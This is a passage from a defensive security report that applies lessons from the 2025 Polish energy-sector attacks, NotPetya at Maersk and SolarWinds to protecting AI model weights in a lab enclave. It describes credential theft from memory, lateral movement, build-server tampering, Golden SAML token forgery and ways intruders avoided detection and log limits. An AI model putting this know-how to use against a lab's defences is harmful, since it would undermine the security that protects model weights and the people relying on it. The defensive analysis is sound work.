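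The utility was a legitimate part of the control software, so a list of approved programs would probably have included it, although a strict list might have blocked the script. A firewall in front of the virtual computer would not have stopped the disc, because it did not arrive over that computer's network connection. Whoever administers the hypervisor effectively has physical access to every machine on it, so a laboratory that runs its enclave on virtual machines has to include the hypervisor and its administrators inside the boundary.

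### The attacks on Polish energy sites, 2025

Ten years after the first Ukrainian blackout, intruders were still getting into energy companies through VPNs that required only a password. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, covers attacks on 29 December 2025 against at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The attackers wanted to destroy equipment and data. They cut the farms' communication with the grid operators, but the farms kept generating electricity.

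At each affected wind or solar site, one device served as both VPN and firewall. Its login page was open to the internet and did not require a second factor. Many sites had divided their networks into segments, but the same device enforced the division, and the attackers had administrator rights on it. They probably used these rights to obtain a VPN login that could reach every segment. CERT Polska notes that without such a login, they could have changed the device's settings instead. A laboratory can avoid this by using separate devices, with separate administrators, for remote access and for the enclave's boundary.

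The large heat plant used jump hosts. The attackers logged in to its VPN portal with accounts that lacked a second factor and found shortcuts to the jump hosts there. Some shortcuts had saved usernames and passwords, so the attackers could open a session on a jump host without logging in again. They then moved to other machines using the same remote desktop program as legitimate users, which helped them avoid suspicion. They reached a domain controller and tried to distribute a wiping program to the whole organisation. Security software stopped it on more than 100 machines after it had begun to overwrite files.

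In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that a second, smaller heat plant had also been attacked that day. Its investigation took more than three months. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs the intruders' route, which probably no one at the plant had considered.

The attackers started at a wind farm's VPN device and moved from there to the farm's mobile router, which had a SIM card for a private mobile network. The regional grid operator ran this network to communicate with equipment at many sites, and its settings allowed any device on it to connect to any other. The attackers scanned the network and found a small industrial controller at the heat plant that still had its default password and was also connected to the plant's control network. They used this controller as a relay, explored the plant for a week, and then stopped the controllers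 that ran a steam turbine and the water treatment. The plant's operators restored it quickly, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

The grid operator required its control system to communicate with each site's equipment over a restricted serial link, and the wind farm complied. But the operator had no requirements for the router's administration page, which was reachable from the farm's ordinary network. CERT Polska found in a survey that permissive settings on such private mobile networks were common in Poland, and it now advises plants to treat a private network they can't inspect as no more trustworthy than the internet.

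### Controlling the remaining connections

E-ISAC's 2016 advice on remote access, written with SANS, is to first ask why each trusted path exists and remove it unless the need outweighs the risk. This is inexpensive, but companies often neglect it. The intruders at Colonial Pipeline in 2021, for example, used a VPN profile that was no longer supposed to be in use. It is also hard to do thoroughly. At the second Polish heat plant, the path ran through three organisations, and none of them would have seen all of it on its own network diagram.

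E-ISAC then recommends routing all remaining remote access through a dedicated segment, where defenders can watch for unusual numbers of connections and for sessions at odd times or of odd lengths. Robert Lee, one of the SANS specialists, said in Dark Reading's *Lessons From The Ukraine Electric Grid Hack* that such monitoring could have revealed several VPN connections at abnormal times. Only one of the six organisations that ICS-CERT visited followed its recommended practices for monitoring control networks, and it was not one of the three that lost power.

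However, an intruder who expects monitoring can adapt to it. Whoever explored the large Polish heat plant between March and July 2025, possibly a different group from the December attackers, worked mostly during business hours. The single entry point still helped, because CERT Polska could later match VPN sessions with remote desktop logins and work out what the attackers had done. Such a reconstruction is useful to a power company that expects another attack, but much less useful to a laboratory whose weights have already been copied.

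The third measure is to limit how long access lasts. E-ISAC suggests letting each user connect only at set times and closing the connection automatically after a fixed period. ICS-CERT recommends that control room operators grant remote access for a limited time, and compares this to maintenance workers locking a machine off while they repair it. A time limit would have made months of quiet exploration harder, but it would have helped less on the day of the attack, since an intruder who knows the control system can open many breakers within one ordinary session.

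Finally, the company has to be able to cut the connections by hand, and E-ISAC advises staff to rehearse this. Staff also have to realise that they are under attack. At the smaller Polish plant, maintenance was under way, and managers at first blamed a contractor's engineers for the shutdown. They began repairs at about 7:30 a.m., but the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10.

These measures and a second factor on the VPN would have made the 2015 attack harder. But a second factor protects only the login, and the other measures mostly shorten remote sessions or make them easier to detect. An intruder who gets into a session can still do anything its owner can. E-ISAC therefore also recommends limiting what each operator can control. Some control systems can assign an "area of responsibility" to a user, a workstation or both. If one workstation controls only the eastern breakers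 and another only the western ones, an intruder on the first can't use it to cut power in the west.

Such limits would probably have reduced the damage in 2015, but it is hard to say by how much. ICS-CERT reports that several people operated breakers at central and regional sites at once, so the intruders might have taken over enough workstations to cover most of the grid. E-ISAC's other suggestion, to make the software require confirmation from the operator, seems weaker because an intruder who controls the operator's mouse can also give that confirmation.

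### Limits on a valid session in a weight enclave

The Ukrainian attacks imply that an intruder can reach a laboratory's weights through an authorised researcher's workstation. The enclave therefore has to limit what a valid session can do, as well as who may open one.

Suppose an intruder has taken over the laptop of a researcher who works on fine-tuning, and she uses her security key to connect to the enclave. If her login gives her a command line on a machine that holds the weights, the intruder can read them as easily as she can. If it gives her only a form for submitting training jobs, with a choice of model, data and settings, the intruder can start bad jobs and read her results. He could waste expensive computing time and perhaps spoil an experiment, but the form has no command for copying the weights. This is the narrow interface that RAND proposes.

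A laboratory can restrict dangerous commands more tightly than a power company can. Dispatchers' software must let them open breakers, but few researchers need to copy a whole model out of the enclave, so the laboratory can leave the copy command out of ordinary sessions. If someone does have to move a model to another data centre, a second person should check the destination independently and then approve the transfer from a different workstation. A second person who only clicks to approve a request prepared by the first adds little protection, particularly if such requests come every day.

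The machines inside the enclave have to enforce these limits. In 2015, some of the intruders' commands came from their own copy of the control program, and the 2016 malware needed no operator's program at all. A restriction enforced only by software on the researcher's laptop would fail against either method. The server should check every request against both the account and the workstation, and refuse anything outside that researcher's projects. It should also count requests across all sessions, because an intruder with ten stolen sessions could get around a per-session limit.

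Some work cannot be requested through a form. The code that interpretability researchers run on the weights could also copy the weights into a file that looks like an experimental result. The laboratory can run such code on machines with no other connection and inspect or restrict the output, but inspection is unreliable when the output is a large table of numbers. Some experiments could use a smaller model. For the rest, the laboratory probably has to strictly limit the size of results, which will rule out some research or slow it down.

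Administrators' access is harder to restrict than researchers' because someone must be able to repair the storage system and the hypervisor. Their sessions should be rarer and shorter than the researchers', and each should cover one task on one machine. For the most powerful functions, the laboratory could require two people at a console inside the building, which would remove the remote route but leave the risk of a dishonest employee.

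ICS-CERT's advice on people who only need to view data is easier to apply. It recommends sending them a copy through a data diode, a device that physically allows traffic in one direction only, rather than relying on a read-only setting in software. The enclave can then send a manager the progress charts from a training run without accepting any connection from the manager's laptop. The diode blocks incoming commands, but data still leaves through it, so the laboratory has to restrict what the charts can contain.

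Sessions should also end without stopping the researcher's jobs. A training run may last for weeks, and staff will resist automatic disconnection if it interrupts one. The enclave can keep running approved jobs after a session closes. The laboratory could then disconnect every researcher on suspicion alone, while the public service continues over a separate connection. The Ukrainian companies could work without their computers because their staff knew how to operate breakers by hand. A laboratory that has never tried working without remote access will probably hesitate to cut it.

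An AI lab may also have less warning than the Ukrainian dispatchers, who saw the cursor move on their screens. An intruder could use a researcher's account in a second session that she cannot see. Unusual traffic is also harder to recognise because researchers keep trying new things, whereas machines on a control network exchange much the same messages every day. The enclave could limit each account to one session at a time and show the owner when and from where the account was last used. These measures would catch a careless intruder, but probably not one who works through the researcher's own laptop while she is away.

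## Administrator credentials shared across a network: NotPetya at Maersk, 2017

On 27 June 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya disabled tens of thousands of Windows computers at A.P. Møller-Maersk, the Danish group that operates nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. Unlike the intruders in Ukraine, who worked by hand, NotPetya spread automatically. It spread so far mainly because computers across the company accepted the same administrators' logins.

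NotPetya arrived in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. About a million companies, or 80 percent of the businesses in Ukraine, used M.E.Doc to file taxes, according to the Columbia University case study *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021). Attackers who probably worked for Russian military intelligence had broken into the software's maker and tampered with its updates, as others later did at SolarWinds. Maersk filed tax returns in Ukraine, so it had installed M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa.

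### Two ways to spread

NotPetya could enter another computer through a flaw in Windows file sharing or by logging in with stolen credentials. The US National Security Agency had found the flaw and written a program to exploit it, EternalBlue, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. Microsoft had already released a fix for newer versions of Windows, so computers with the fix were safe from this method.

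The other method was to steal credentials, which required no software flaw. Windows keeps the credentials of people who have logged in to a computer in memory, so that they don't have to retype a password each time they open a shared folder. A program with high enough privileges can read these credentials. The best-known tool for this is Mimikatz, which a French programmer wrote to show that the problem was real. Steinberg and colleagues say that NotPetya's makers built it into their malware. According to the podcast Darknet Diaries, Mimikatz can show the passwords of everyone who has logged in since the computer last restarted.

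Gofman, a security researcher at Microsoft, worked out the sequence in 2017. NotPetya first queried the network for a list of workstations and domain controllers. If it could reach a domain controller, it also looked up which other ranges of network addresses the company used and continued searching there. On each machine, it then tried to open a hidden folder that Windows reserves for administrators. It used the account it was already running under and, in Gofman's laboratory tests, one more account from memory, apparently the last one there. If the folder opened, NotPetya copied itself into it and started the copy with PsExec, the Microsoft tool also linked to the Target malware, or with the similar WMIC. It exploited the Windows flaw only if all this failed.

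A hypothetical company has three Windows machines, all with the latest security updates: an accountant's computer that runs M.E.Doc, a file server, and the domain controller. On Monday the domain administrator logs in to the file server to check its disks. On Tuesday morning a support technician logs in to the accountant's computer to fix a printer problem. Her account has administrator rights on that computer and on the file server. The tampered M.E.Doc update arrives that afternoon.

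NotPetya starts on the accountant's computer and finds the technician's credentials in memory. The technician is an administrator on the file server, so NotPetya can use her credentials to copy itself there. On the file server it finds the domain administrator's credentials and uses them to get into the domain controller. Security updates have closed the Windows flaw on all three machines, but NotPetya does not need the flaw to spread this way. ISACA's *Petya/NotPetya* quotes a blogger who says this method works on a fully patched system because PsExec is a regular Microsoft tool and not an exploit.

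The company could have confined NotPetya to the first machine by giving the technician an account that worked only on staff computers. Microsoft also offers a tool that sets a different random password for the built-in administrator account on each machine, so that a password stolen from one does not work on another. The tool would not have helped here, because the technician and the domain administrator used accounts that were valid on several machines.

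### Seven minutes at Maersk

*NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* (Computer Weekly, 2019) reports a 2019 conference talk by Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief at the time of the attack. Banks said that Maersk had installed the fix for the flaw that EternalBlue used. But the day before the attack, a domain administrator had logged in to the server that ran M.E.Doc, inventoried it for a coming move to the cloud, and logged off. The first credentials that NotPetya stole were therefore valid on computers throughout the company, so it did not need an intermediate machine like the file server in the three-machine example.

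Banks said that NotPetya infected 55,000 user computers and 7,000 servers in seven minutes, or close to 150 machines a second, and then more or less ran out of machines to infect. Andy Powell, who became Maersk's security chief a year after the attack, also said that most of the damage took seven minutes, in a talk covered by Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* (2019). The Daily Swig's report of the same talk, *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*, says that NotPetya crippled the network in seven minutes and did most of the damage within an hour.

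Steinberg and colleagues write that staff needed about two hours to disconnect the global network, while Banks, in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), says the shutdown took six to eight hours. On either account, staff could not have reacted in time. Of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office, eight still worked. Maersk has since installed software that disconnects a suspicious machine before contacting its owner. Banks credits this software with limiting a later attack by a related program, Bad Rabbit, to one employee's computer in Russia, although he acknowledges that the attack was not identical to NotPetya.

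The counts of destroyed machines roughly agree. In 2019 Banks said that 49,000 laptops and about 3,500 of 6,200 servers were destroyed, which does not fit his own figure of 7,000 infected servers. Security Affairs' *Maersk chair revealed its company reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 Servers* reports that Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. About 10,000 people from IBM and the consulting firm Deloitte joined Banks's own staff, and he also borrowed cloud engineers from companies that NotPetya had not hit. Microsoft broke the encryption on the infected PCs but would have had to decrypt each one separately, so Maersk rebuilt them.

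Estimates of Maersk's recovery time vary with the definition of recovery. In Maersk's *Q2 2017 Earnings Call Transcript* (2017), the chief executive, Søren Skou, told investors that most applications and normal shipping volumes had returned after two weeks. Steinberg and colleagues give nearly two months for a full recovery, and Banks gives three months.

The cost is less certain. In August 2017, Maersk expected to lose $200 million to $300 million, and BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory* gives a final figure of $250 million to $300 million, mostly from business lost in July and August. In 2019, Banks spoke of $350 million in lost revenue. In 2025, he said the attack and recovery cost $700 million, excluding lost revenue. Maersk may have spread some of the rebuilding costs over later budgets, but nobody has published a breakdown explaining the difference.

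Maersk used manual processes to keep most of its cargo moving. The attack paralysed 17 of its 76 port terminals, and staff took bookings through WhatsApp and private Gmail accounts. Banks said 95 percent of containers still arrived on time, partly because port authorities let Maersk move goods for four weeks and file the customs papers later.

### The domain controllers

Maersk had backups of most of its individual servers, according to Steinberg and colleagues, so The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the Most Devastating Cyber Attack in History* is wrong to suggest that it had none. But its only backups of Active Directory were ones that NotPetya could reach. About 150 domain controllers around the world held synchronized copies of the same directory, and if one failed, staff could restore it from any of the others. This works well against a broken disk or a fire in one building, but it gave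 no protection against a program that could enter every domain controller with the same credentials, and NotPetya destroyed almost all of them at once.

One copy of Maersk's directory survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. Steinberg and colleagues, who rely heavily on a 2018 article in *Wired*, place it in Ghana. In their account, the office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and gave it to a colleague, who flew on to Britain. Banks and Powell both say the copy was in Lagos, Nigeria, but they disagree about how it was retrieved. Banks says a company jet collected the hard drive, while Powell says the server was flown to Copenhagen. BTW Media points out that the Ghana story is journalism, not an official forensic report. Banks was in charge of the recovery and is probably the better witness, but in every version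 Maersk kept its directory by luck.

Banks thought this copy saved Maersk up to four weeks, but restoring Active Directory still took nine days. Powell called that "not good enough" and thought a company should aim for 24 hours, because it cannot repair much else until people and machines can log in again.

### How far the network was unsegmented

The Cipher Brief describes Maersk as having "flat networks with no segmentation", but its account is based on the *Wired* article, not on inside knowledge of the company. Steinberg and colleagues, who used the same article, are more careful. They report that Maersk's own IT managers had warned of "insufficient network segmentation", which means the network may still have had some. They also report that the company planned and budgeted for a redesign but never carried it out, because it did not count towards the managers' pay.

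To get from Odessa to Copenhagen, NotPetya had to connect to other computers' file-sharing service, so Maersk must have allowed such connections between offices in different countries. The damage is less clear evidence of whether particular departments or systems had their own boundaries. A firewall could have stood in front of some of them and still let NotPetya through, because machines that use Active Directory must be able to reach a domain controller, and companies often let domain controllers and management servers connect back. Once NotPetya was on those servers, it may have had a permitted path into segments that it could not have entered directly from Odessa.

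People who worked at Maersk put less weight on segmentation than the commentators do. Gavin Ashton, who worked on identity and access management there, wrote an account of the attack in 2020, and Sekurak's *Jak ransomware skutecznie przejął setki kontrolerów domen na świecie w jednej firmie?* (2020) published extracts from it. Ashton thought that segmentation would have slowed the spread, but that "the fundamental risk we had failed to address was management of privileged access". Staff often gave service accounts, which programs use to log in, full administrator rights on a machine just to make things work, and several applications would share one such account. Ashton and his colleagues had argued for better controls for two years.

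Ashton also thought that patching would have helped, and Steinberg and colleagues mention servers running Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer updated. Banks's claim that Maersk had patched appropriately may therefore be too generous. But if he is right about the domain administrator, patching would have made little difference, because NotPetya could have used the same login to enter both old and new servers.

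Banks guessed that NotPetya would have hit only 400 to 500 machines if nobody at Maersk had held permanent administrator rights. At a payments company where he had worked before, staff had to request such rights for each job and lost them after a limited time. Under that system, the rights of the administrator who logged in to the M.E.Doc server would normally have expired by the next day, and his stolen credentials would have given NotPetya little access. The guess is plausible, but Banks did not explain how he reached it. Maersk would also have had to clean up Ashton's service accounts, because programs that run all day cannot request rights for each job.

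Ashton and Banks may be right about which failure mattered more, but neither is neutral. Ashton worked in identity management. Banks said that people usually asked him first whether Maersk had patched, which gave him a reason to stress other causes. Segmentation could also have worked even against valid administrator credentials, if the firewalls had blocked file sharing and remote administration between offices. According to Powell, Maersk examined at length whether it could have stopped the attack and concluded that it could not, but that it could have contained it better. That conclusion is consistent with both explanations.

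### What NotPetya spared

Ashton wrote that the attack hit every Windows computer in the company's domain. Banks wrote that the Linux servers, mainframes and storage network escaped, presumably because NotPetya was written for Windows. The backups therefore survived, but the index that listed them was on an infected server. In Maersk (2017), a presentation to investors, the company said it had kept full control of its ships throughout.

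According to the same presentation, the attack mainly affected Maersk Line, the terminal operator APM Terminals and the freight forwarder Damco. Skou added that the effect on the group's oil, drilling and tanker companies was very limited and that their customers noticed nothing. These companies may have had their own networks or Active Directory domains, which would be good evidence that separation works, but Maersk has never said so publicly. Maersk also shut down several systems as a precaution, so the list of affected businesses does not show exactly where NotPetya spread.

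It is clearer why the other survivors escaped. They ran a different operating system or had no power, and were not saved by a firewall. The large clusters that train AI models mostly run Linux, which could give a laboratory some reassurance. But Linux administrators also use central login systems, and often a single digital key that thousands of servers accept. An intruder who steals such a key can move between those servers much as NotPetya moved between Windows machines.

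### The identity system as a protected asset

Whoever controls an identity system can enter every segment that relies on it. They can add themselves to the group allowed into a segment, reset a researcher's password, or in some systems forge the proof of a successful login. A domain controller can also distribute software, which is how the attackers at the large Polish heat plant tried to spread their wiping program in 2025. Companies should therefore protect the identity system at least as strictly as the most valuable segment that relies on it, even though it contains no payment records or model weights and can look like office infrastructure.

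An intruder can also take control of a domain controller through the hypervisor it runs on, the server that backs it up or the laptop its administrator works from. At Maersk, the M.E.Doc server, used for Ukrainian tax returns, effectively gave the same control because a domain administrator had logged in to it. Gofman recommends dedicated workstations for administrators, which keep powerful credentials off ordinary machines. Even with such workstations, Maersk could still have lost its network if the administrator had kept logging in to the M.E.Doc server. It also needed a technical rule that blocked domain administrators from logging in to such servers.

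Jump hosts need particular care because sending all administrators through one machine gathers their credentials there. Darknet Diaries notes that Mimikatz can collect the passwords of a huge number of employees from a shared machine of this kind. A company can reduce the risk by running a fresh copy of the jump host for each session and deleting it afterwards, so that one administrator's credentials are never in memory when the next one logs in.

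### Separate accounts for a weight enclave

NotPetya destroyed data at Maersk but, as far as anyone knows, stole nothing of value, and the company reported that no data had leaked to outsiders. The attack shows how much of a network an intruder can reach with one set of credentials, but it provides little evidence about theft. Someone stealing weights would have to find the right files, obtain them in unencrypted form and send them out, none of which NotPetya attempted. Maersk noticed the attack within minutes because its screens went dark. A thief with the same administrator's login could have reached just as much of the network, but would have avoided attention and might have stayed for months. Defences against stolen credentials therefore have to work even when nobody has noticed the intrusion.

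A weight enclave therefore needs its own identity system. Active Directory allows one domain to trust another so that people can use a single account in both, and the enclave must have no such trust with the office domain. No administrator account may be valid in both. An administrator who works in both should have two accounts with different passwords and security keys, and should use the enclave account only on the enclave's workstations. The passwords should differ because people tend to reuse them, and an intruder who finds one on an office computer will try it in the enclave.

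Letting the office network accept enclave accounts is dangerous too, because an administrator could log in to an office server with one and leave its credentials in that server's memory, as happened on the M.E.Doc server. The rule also has to cover the accounts that programs use. A backup program that logs in to both office and enclave servers with the same account would undo the separation, however careful administrators were.

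The laboratory can check much of this with two simple tests. It can disconnect the office's identity system for an hour and see whether enclave staff can still log in and work. If they can't, some part of the enclave depends on that system. It can also try to log in to every machine in the enclave with the office's most powerful administrator account. Every attempt should fail, but that would show only that this account doesn't work. Testers would still need to look for indirect routes, such as an office tool that can reset enclave passwords.

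A second identity system adds another way to log in, which RAND's advice on single sign-on was meant to avoid, and a small system that few people look after may miss updates. People who leave the company may also keep their enclave accounts because nobody remembers to close them. The office's personnel system could send the enclave a daily list of leavers, which the enclave would use only to close accounts. An intruder in the personnel system could then lock researchers out but could not give himself access. For an enclave with perhaps a few hundred users, this extra work seems small compared with the risk that one stolen office login opens everything.

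Inside the enclave, administrator rights should expire after each job. MITRE ATT&CK's *Privileged Account Management* (2019) lists commercial tools that grant such temporary rights. An intruder could still use credentials stolen during a job, so the rights should also cover only the machine that needs work. A separate identity system stops office credentials from working in the enclave, but if every enclave administrator can log in to every machine there, the enclave would be as open internally as Maersk's network was.

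### An offline copy from which to rebuild

A laboratory also needs an offline copy of the enclave's identity system. Banks now assumes that an attacker will attack any backup connected to the network, and suggests disconnecting backups in weekly rotation. He considered the problem unsolved for cloud backups, which are fairly easy to disconnect but not to reconnect.

The copy of the directory on Maersk's surviving domain controller was useful partly because NotPetya was so fast. It dated from just before the attack, and nobody has reported finding anything wrong with it. A thief who has been in an enclave for six months may have created accounts that are in every recent copy. The laboratory should therefore keep copies from several dates and a signed paper list of who should have access, and compare the restored accounts with that list before anyone logs in.

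An intruder may be able to recover passwords from the copy, so it belongs in a safe that two people must open together. The copy does not have to include the weights. A laboratory will probably want to back those up too, since training a replacement is so expensive, but each additional copy of the weights is another target for a thief. The laboratory should encrypt the weights backup and keep the key somewhere else.

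Staff will also need everyday things that are easy to overlook before the network fails. At Maersk the internet telephones failed, and Banks had his assistant write phone numbers on paper. The barriers and gates at the Copenhagen office stopped working. Maersk planned to send the new installation to its offices on USB sticks but could not find enough in the shops. A laboratory can find most such gaps by rebuilding the identity system on spare machines once or twice a year, using only what is in the safe.

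Powell's 24-hour target matters for theft as well as destruction. If a laboratory suspects that an intruder controls the enclave's identity system, the safe response is to switch the system off and rebuild it from a clean copy. Managers may agree to this on fairly weak evidence if they expect it to take a day. If they expect it to lock administrators and researchers out of the enclave for nine days, they will probably want proof first, and the thief can keep copying the weights while they look for it.

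## Tampered software and forged logins: SolarWinds, 2020

Between March and June 2020, the Texan software company SolarWinds released updates that Russian intelligence had tampered with to gain hidden access to customers' networks. NotPetya had also arrived in a tampered update, to the accounting program M.E.Doc, but it attacked every machine it could reach. The SolarWinds intruders wanted to spy, so they ignored most customers who received the update and worked by hand inside the networks of a few.

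The intruders first entered SolarWinds' build system and added their own code to the company's product. In a separate crossing, inside the networks of customers they had chosen, they moved from a monitoring server to the key that signs login tokens, and from there to email in Microsoft's cloud.

The product was Orion, which organisations use to monitor and manage the equipment on their networks. This requires access to most of that equipment. According to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, administrators commonly gave Orion "pervasive privileges", which made it a valuable target.

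### The crossing into the build system

How the intruders first got into SolarWinds is unknown. SolarWinds' *An investigative update of the cyberattack*, published about five months after the discovery, lists three likely routes: an undiscovered flaw in another company's product, guessed passwords, or a deceptive email or similar trick. The company ruled out a known flaw that its staff had failed to fix. It first dated the break-in to 4 September 2019 (Krebs on Security, 2021), but its chief executive later dated it to January 2019, according to the US Congress's audit office (GAO, *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents*, 2022).

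For at least nine months the intruders used stolen credentials to explore the company's development environment, internal systems and email. SolarWinds describes all of these as one "shared IT environment", so it is hard to tell how well its offices were separated from its build servers. It later tightened its firewall rules to limit traffic between internal machines, which suggests that the old rules were fairly loose. The intruders also moved files to a jump host, a machine with connections on both sides of a boundary, which can be used to take data out as well as to get in. SolarWinds believes they moved the files there to get them out.

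The intruders changed Orion's source code just before the compiler translated it into a runnable program. *SUNSPOT*, a report by CrowdStrike, a security company that helped SolarWinds investigate, describes the small program they used. The program, also called SUNSPOT, started whenever the build server did. Every second it looked for MsBuild, the Microsoft tool that runs a compilation, and read the tool's instructions from memory to see whether MsBuild was building Orion. If so, SUNSPOT replaced one source file, InventoryManager.cs, with a version that contained a backdoor (a hidden means of remote access) that investigators named SUNBURST. After the build finished, SUNSPOT restored the original file.

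A developer who opened the file before or after a build would have found nothing wrong with it. SolarWinds found that the intruders had never changed its source code repository. Many companies have a second developer review every change to the repository, but that reviewer would have seen only clean code and missed the tampering.

SUNSPOT's makers worked hard to avoid build errors, because a failed build would have led developers to investigate. SUNSPOT calculated the source file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and replaced the file only if the hash matched the expected one. The inserted code switched off compiler warnings about itself. The intruders could also signal SUNSPOT to finish its current work before quitting, so that it never left a file half replaced. To know the right hash, the intruders must have had the exact source file beforehand, which fits SolarWinds' belief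 that they had collected files containing Orion's source code.

### What the signature proved

SolarWinds signed the tampered file with its genuine certificate. To sign a program, a software maker calculates the hash of the finished file and processes it with a private key that only the maker should have. The customer's computer checks the result with a matching public key. If someone has altered the file since the maker signed it, the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

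The intruders altered Orion before SolarWinds signed it, so the update passed every customer's signature check. A valid signature shows that a file went through SolarWinds' release process and hasn't been changed since, but not that it is harmless, because the process signs whatever the build server produces. Signing is still useful because without it an intruder could tamper with an update anywhere between the maker and the customer. But it may also have made customers less suspicious. Microsoft noted that the attackers ran little risk of detection because people trusted the signed program.

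Testing the update on a spare machine would probably not have exposed the backdoor either. SUNBURST did nothing for up to two weeks after installation, and it stopped if it found signs that it was on an analyst's machine. A customer who tested the update for a few days would have seen Orion working normally.

To avoid SUNBURST by delaying updates, a customer would have had to hold back every update for about nine months. The first tampered update came out in late March, and the public learned of the backdoor in December. During that time, the customer would have been exposed to every flaw that SolarWinds fixed. After the attack, CISA still advised installing Orion updates within 48 hours.

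### Timeline and number of victims

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 | Earliest reported access to SolarWinds' systems |
| October 2019 | Intruders test whether they can insert code into Orion |
| 20 February 2020 | Probable build date of the SUNSPOT program that investigators found |
| Late March to early June 2020 | Customers can download the tampered updates |
| November 2020 | A security company finds the first evidence of the campaign |
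| 12 December 2020 | The security company FireEye tells SolarWinds about the backdoor |
| 13 December 2020 | CISA orders federal agencies to disconnect affected Orion servers |
| April 2021 | The US government attributes the campaign to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service |

Most of these dates come from GAO and SolarWinds. The date of FireEye's warning comes from the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*, which draws on an investigation by New York's financial regulator. The regulator put the test run slightly earlier, around September 2019.

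SolarWinds notified roughly 33,000 Orion customers, according to Security Affairs' *SolarWinds confirms 18,000 customers may have been impacted*. Up to 18,000 of them had downloaded a tampered version. Some never installed it, and others installed it only on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact its operators. The figure of 18,000 that news reports often gave for hacked customers is therefore too high.

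SolarWinds estimated that the intruders actually hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST. It based this on a sample of DNS records, which show when computers look up the address of an internet name. SolarWinds had an obvious interest in a low figure, and a sample can miss victims. But the US government also thought the number was far below 18,000, and GAO repeats the company's estimate. GAO also cites a National Security Council official who said that nine federal agencies were among the victims.

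The estimate leaves out organisations that the same intruders entered in other ways. CISA investigated cases with signs of forged logins but no affected copy of Orion. In some, the intruders had guessed passwords or used poorly protected administrator accounts reachable from outside. In slides published with Nickels (2021), *Key CTI Takeaways from “SolarWinds”*, the security trainer Mike Murr put the share of victims who did not run SolarWinds' software at 30 percent. So although the tampered update was a very good way in, these intruders could often get in without it.

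### The crossing from Orion to the signing key

Once active, SUNBURST looked up a domain name whose first part was different for each victim and included encoded information about the infected machine. The intruders' reply could direct the backdoor to another server, from which they controlled it by hand. This let them choose which of the organisations that had installed the update to enter. They disguised the traffic as Orion's normal communication with SolarWinds.

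According to Microsoft, the intruders typically then stole credentials from memory, moved to other machines and repeated this until they had a powerful enough account. They explored Active Directory with a renamed copy of AdFind, an ordinary search tool. They were looking for the server that ran Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), which lets employees use their office accounts for cloud services. This server stores the key that signs login tokens.

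A firewall between Orion and the AD FS server may have made little difference if Orion's privileged accounts worked on both sides. In its cleanup instructions, CISA counted every machine that shared a trust relationship or any account credentials with Orion as part of the same network.

### How a forged login token works

The tokens follow a standard called Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML). Reiner (2017), in *Golden SAML*, explains how such a login works. Suppose an employee wants to read her email in the cloud:

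1. She opens the email service in her browser.
2. The service redirects her browser to her employer's identity system.
3. The identity system asks for her password and a second proof of identity. If both are correct, it writes a token with her name and an expiry time, and signs it with its private key.
4. Her browser passes the token to the email service, which checks the signature with the matching public key and lets her in.

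The email service never receives her password or her second proof of identity. The token's signature shows only that someone with the right private key has vouched for her. An intruder who has copied that key can write a token with her name in it, sign it, and start at the fourth step. The email service cannot distinguish this token from a real one by its signature.

Multi-factor authentication fails here because it takes place in the third step, which the intruder skips. Microsoft explains that the service treats a signed token as evidence that the employee has already given her second proof, since the identity system is supposed to sign only after that check. Even a physical security key locked in a safe would not stop the intruder from logging in as her.

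Reiner, of the security company CyberArk, published this technique three years before the SolarWinds attack came to light. He named it after the "golden ticket", an older way of forging Windows logins. The forger chooses the user, the permissions and the expiry time, and can work from almost anywhere. Changing the user's password has no effect on the forged token. Reiner also found that the signing key was not renewed automatically. Microsoft's *Customer guidance on recent nation state cyber attacks* (2020) warned that the intruders could impersonate any existing user, including the most privileged. According to Reiner, some services would even accept a user who did not exist. To copy the key, he needed only the account that AD FS ran under, not control of the whole domain.

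The intruders could also forge logins without stealing a key. With administrator rights in the cloud identity system, they could add their own certificate to its list of trusted signers. Microsoft reported that they had done this, and CISA believed that an intruder had used the same technique in an incident it handled. A login forged this way bypasses the victim's own identity system, which may keep no record of it.

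To read email in bulk, the intruders often added their own credentials to applications that already had permission to read mailboxes, so their downloads looked much like the application's usual activity. They were interested in the email of IT staff and of the people responding to the intrusion, so they may have read the plans of victims who discussed their response by email. Some types of Microsoft 365 licence did not include logging of such access. Even where logging was on, the email service stopped recording reads for 24 hours once it had made more than 1,000 entries in less than a day, so the logs could be least complete where the intruders had read the most.

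Moving the identity system to the cloud does not prevent forged logins. Semperis (2024), a security company, announced a variant called Silver SAML that forges logins to applications relying on a cloud identity system. In 2023, intruders forged logins with a stolen Microsoft signing key.

Defenders can still detect forged tokens by comparing logs. Each token that a service accepts should correspond to a login at the identity system, so CISA advised defenders to investigate any token without a matching login. It also suggested looking for tokens valid for 24 hours when one hour is usual. A careful forger will get the expiry time right, but faking the matching login is harder because it requires tampering with the identity system's logs. An organisation can only make this comparison if it keeps both sets of logs, and GAO found that agencies had kept their data unevenly, which limited the evidence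 investigators could collect.

### Whether a firewall would have stopped SUNBURST

In early 2021, Senator Ron Wyden asked CISA whether agencies could have neutralised the backdoor by using firewalls to block outgoing internet connections from their Orion servers. SolarWinds' chief executive had told Wyden's office that Orion did not need to contact unknown servers, and that connecting to SolarWinds itself added only limited functions.

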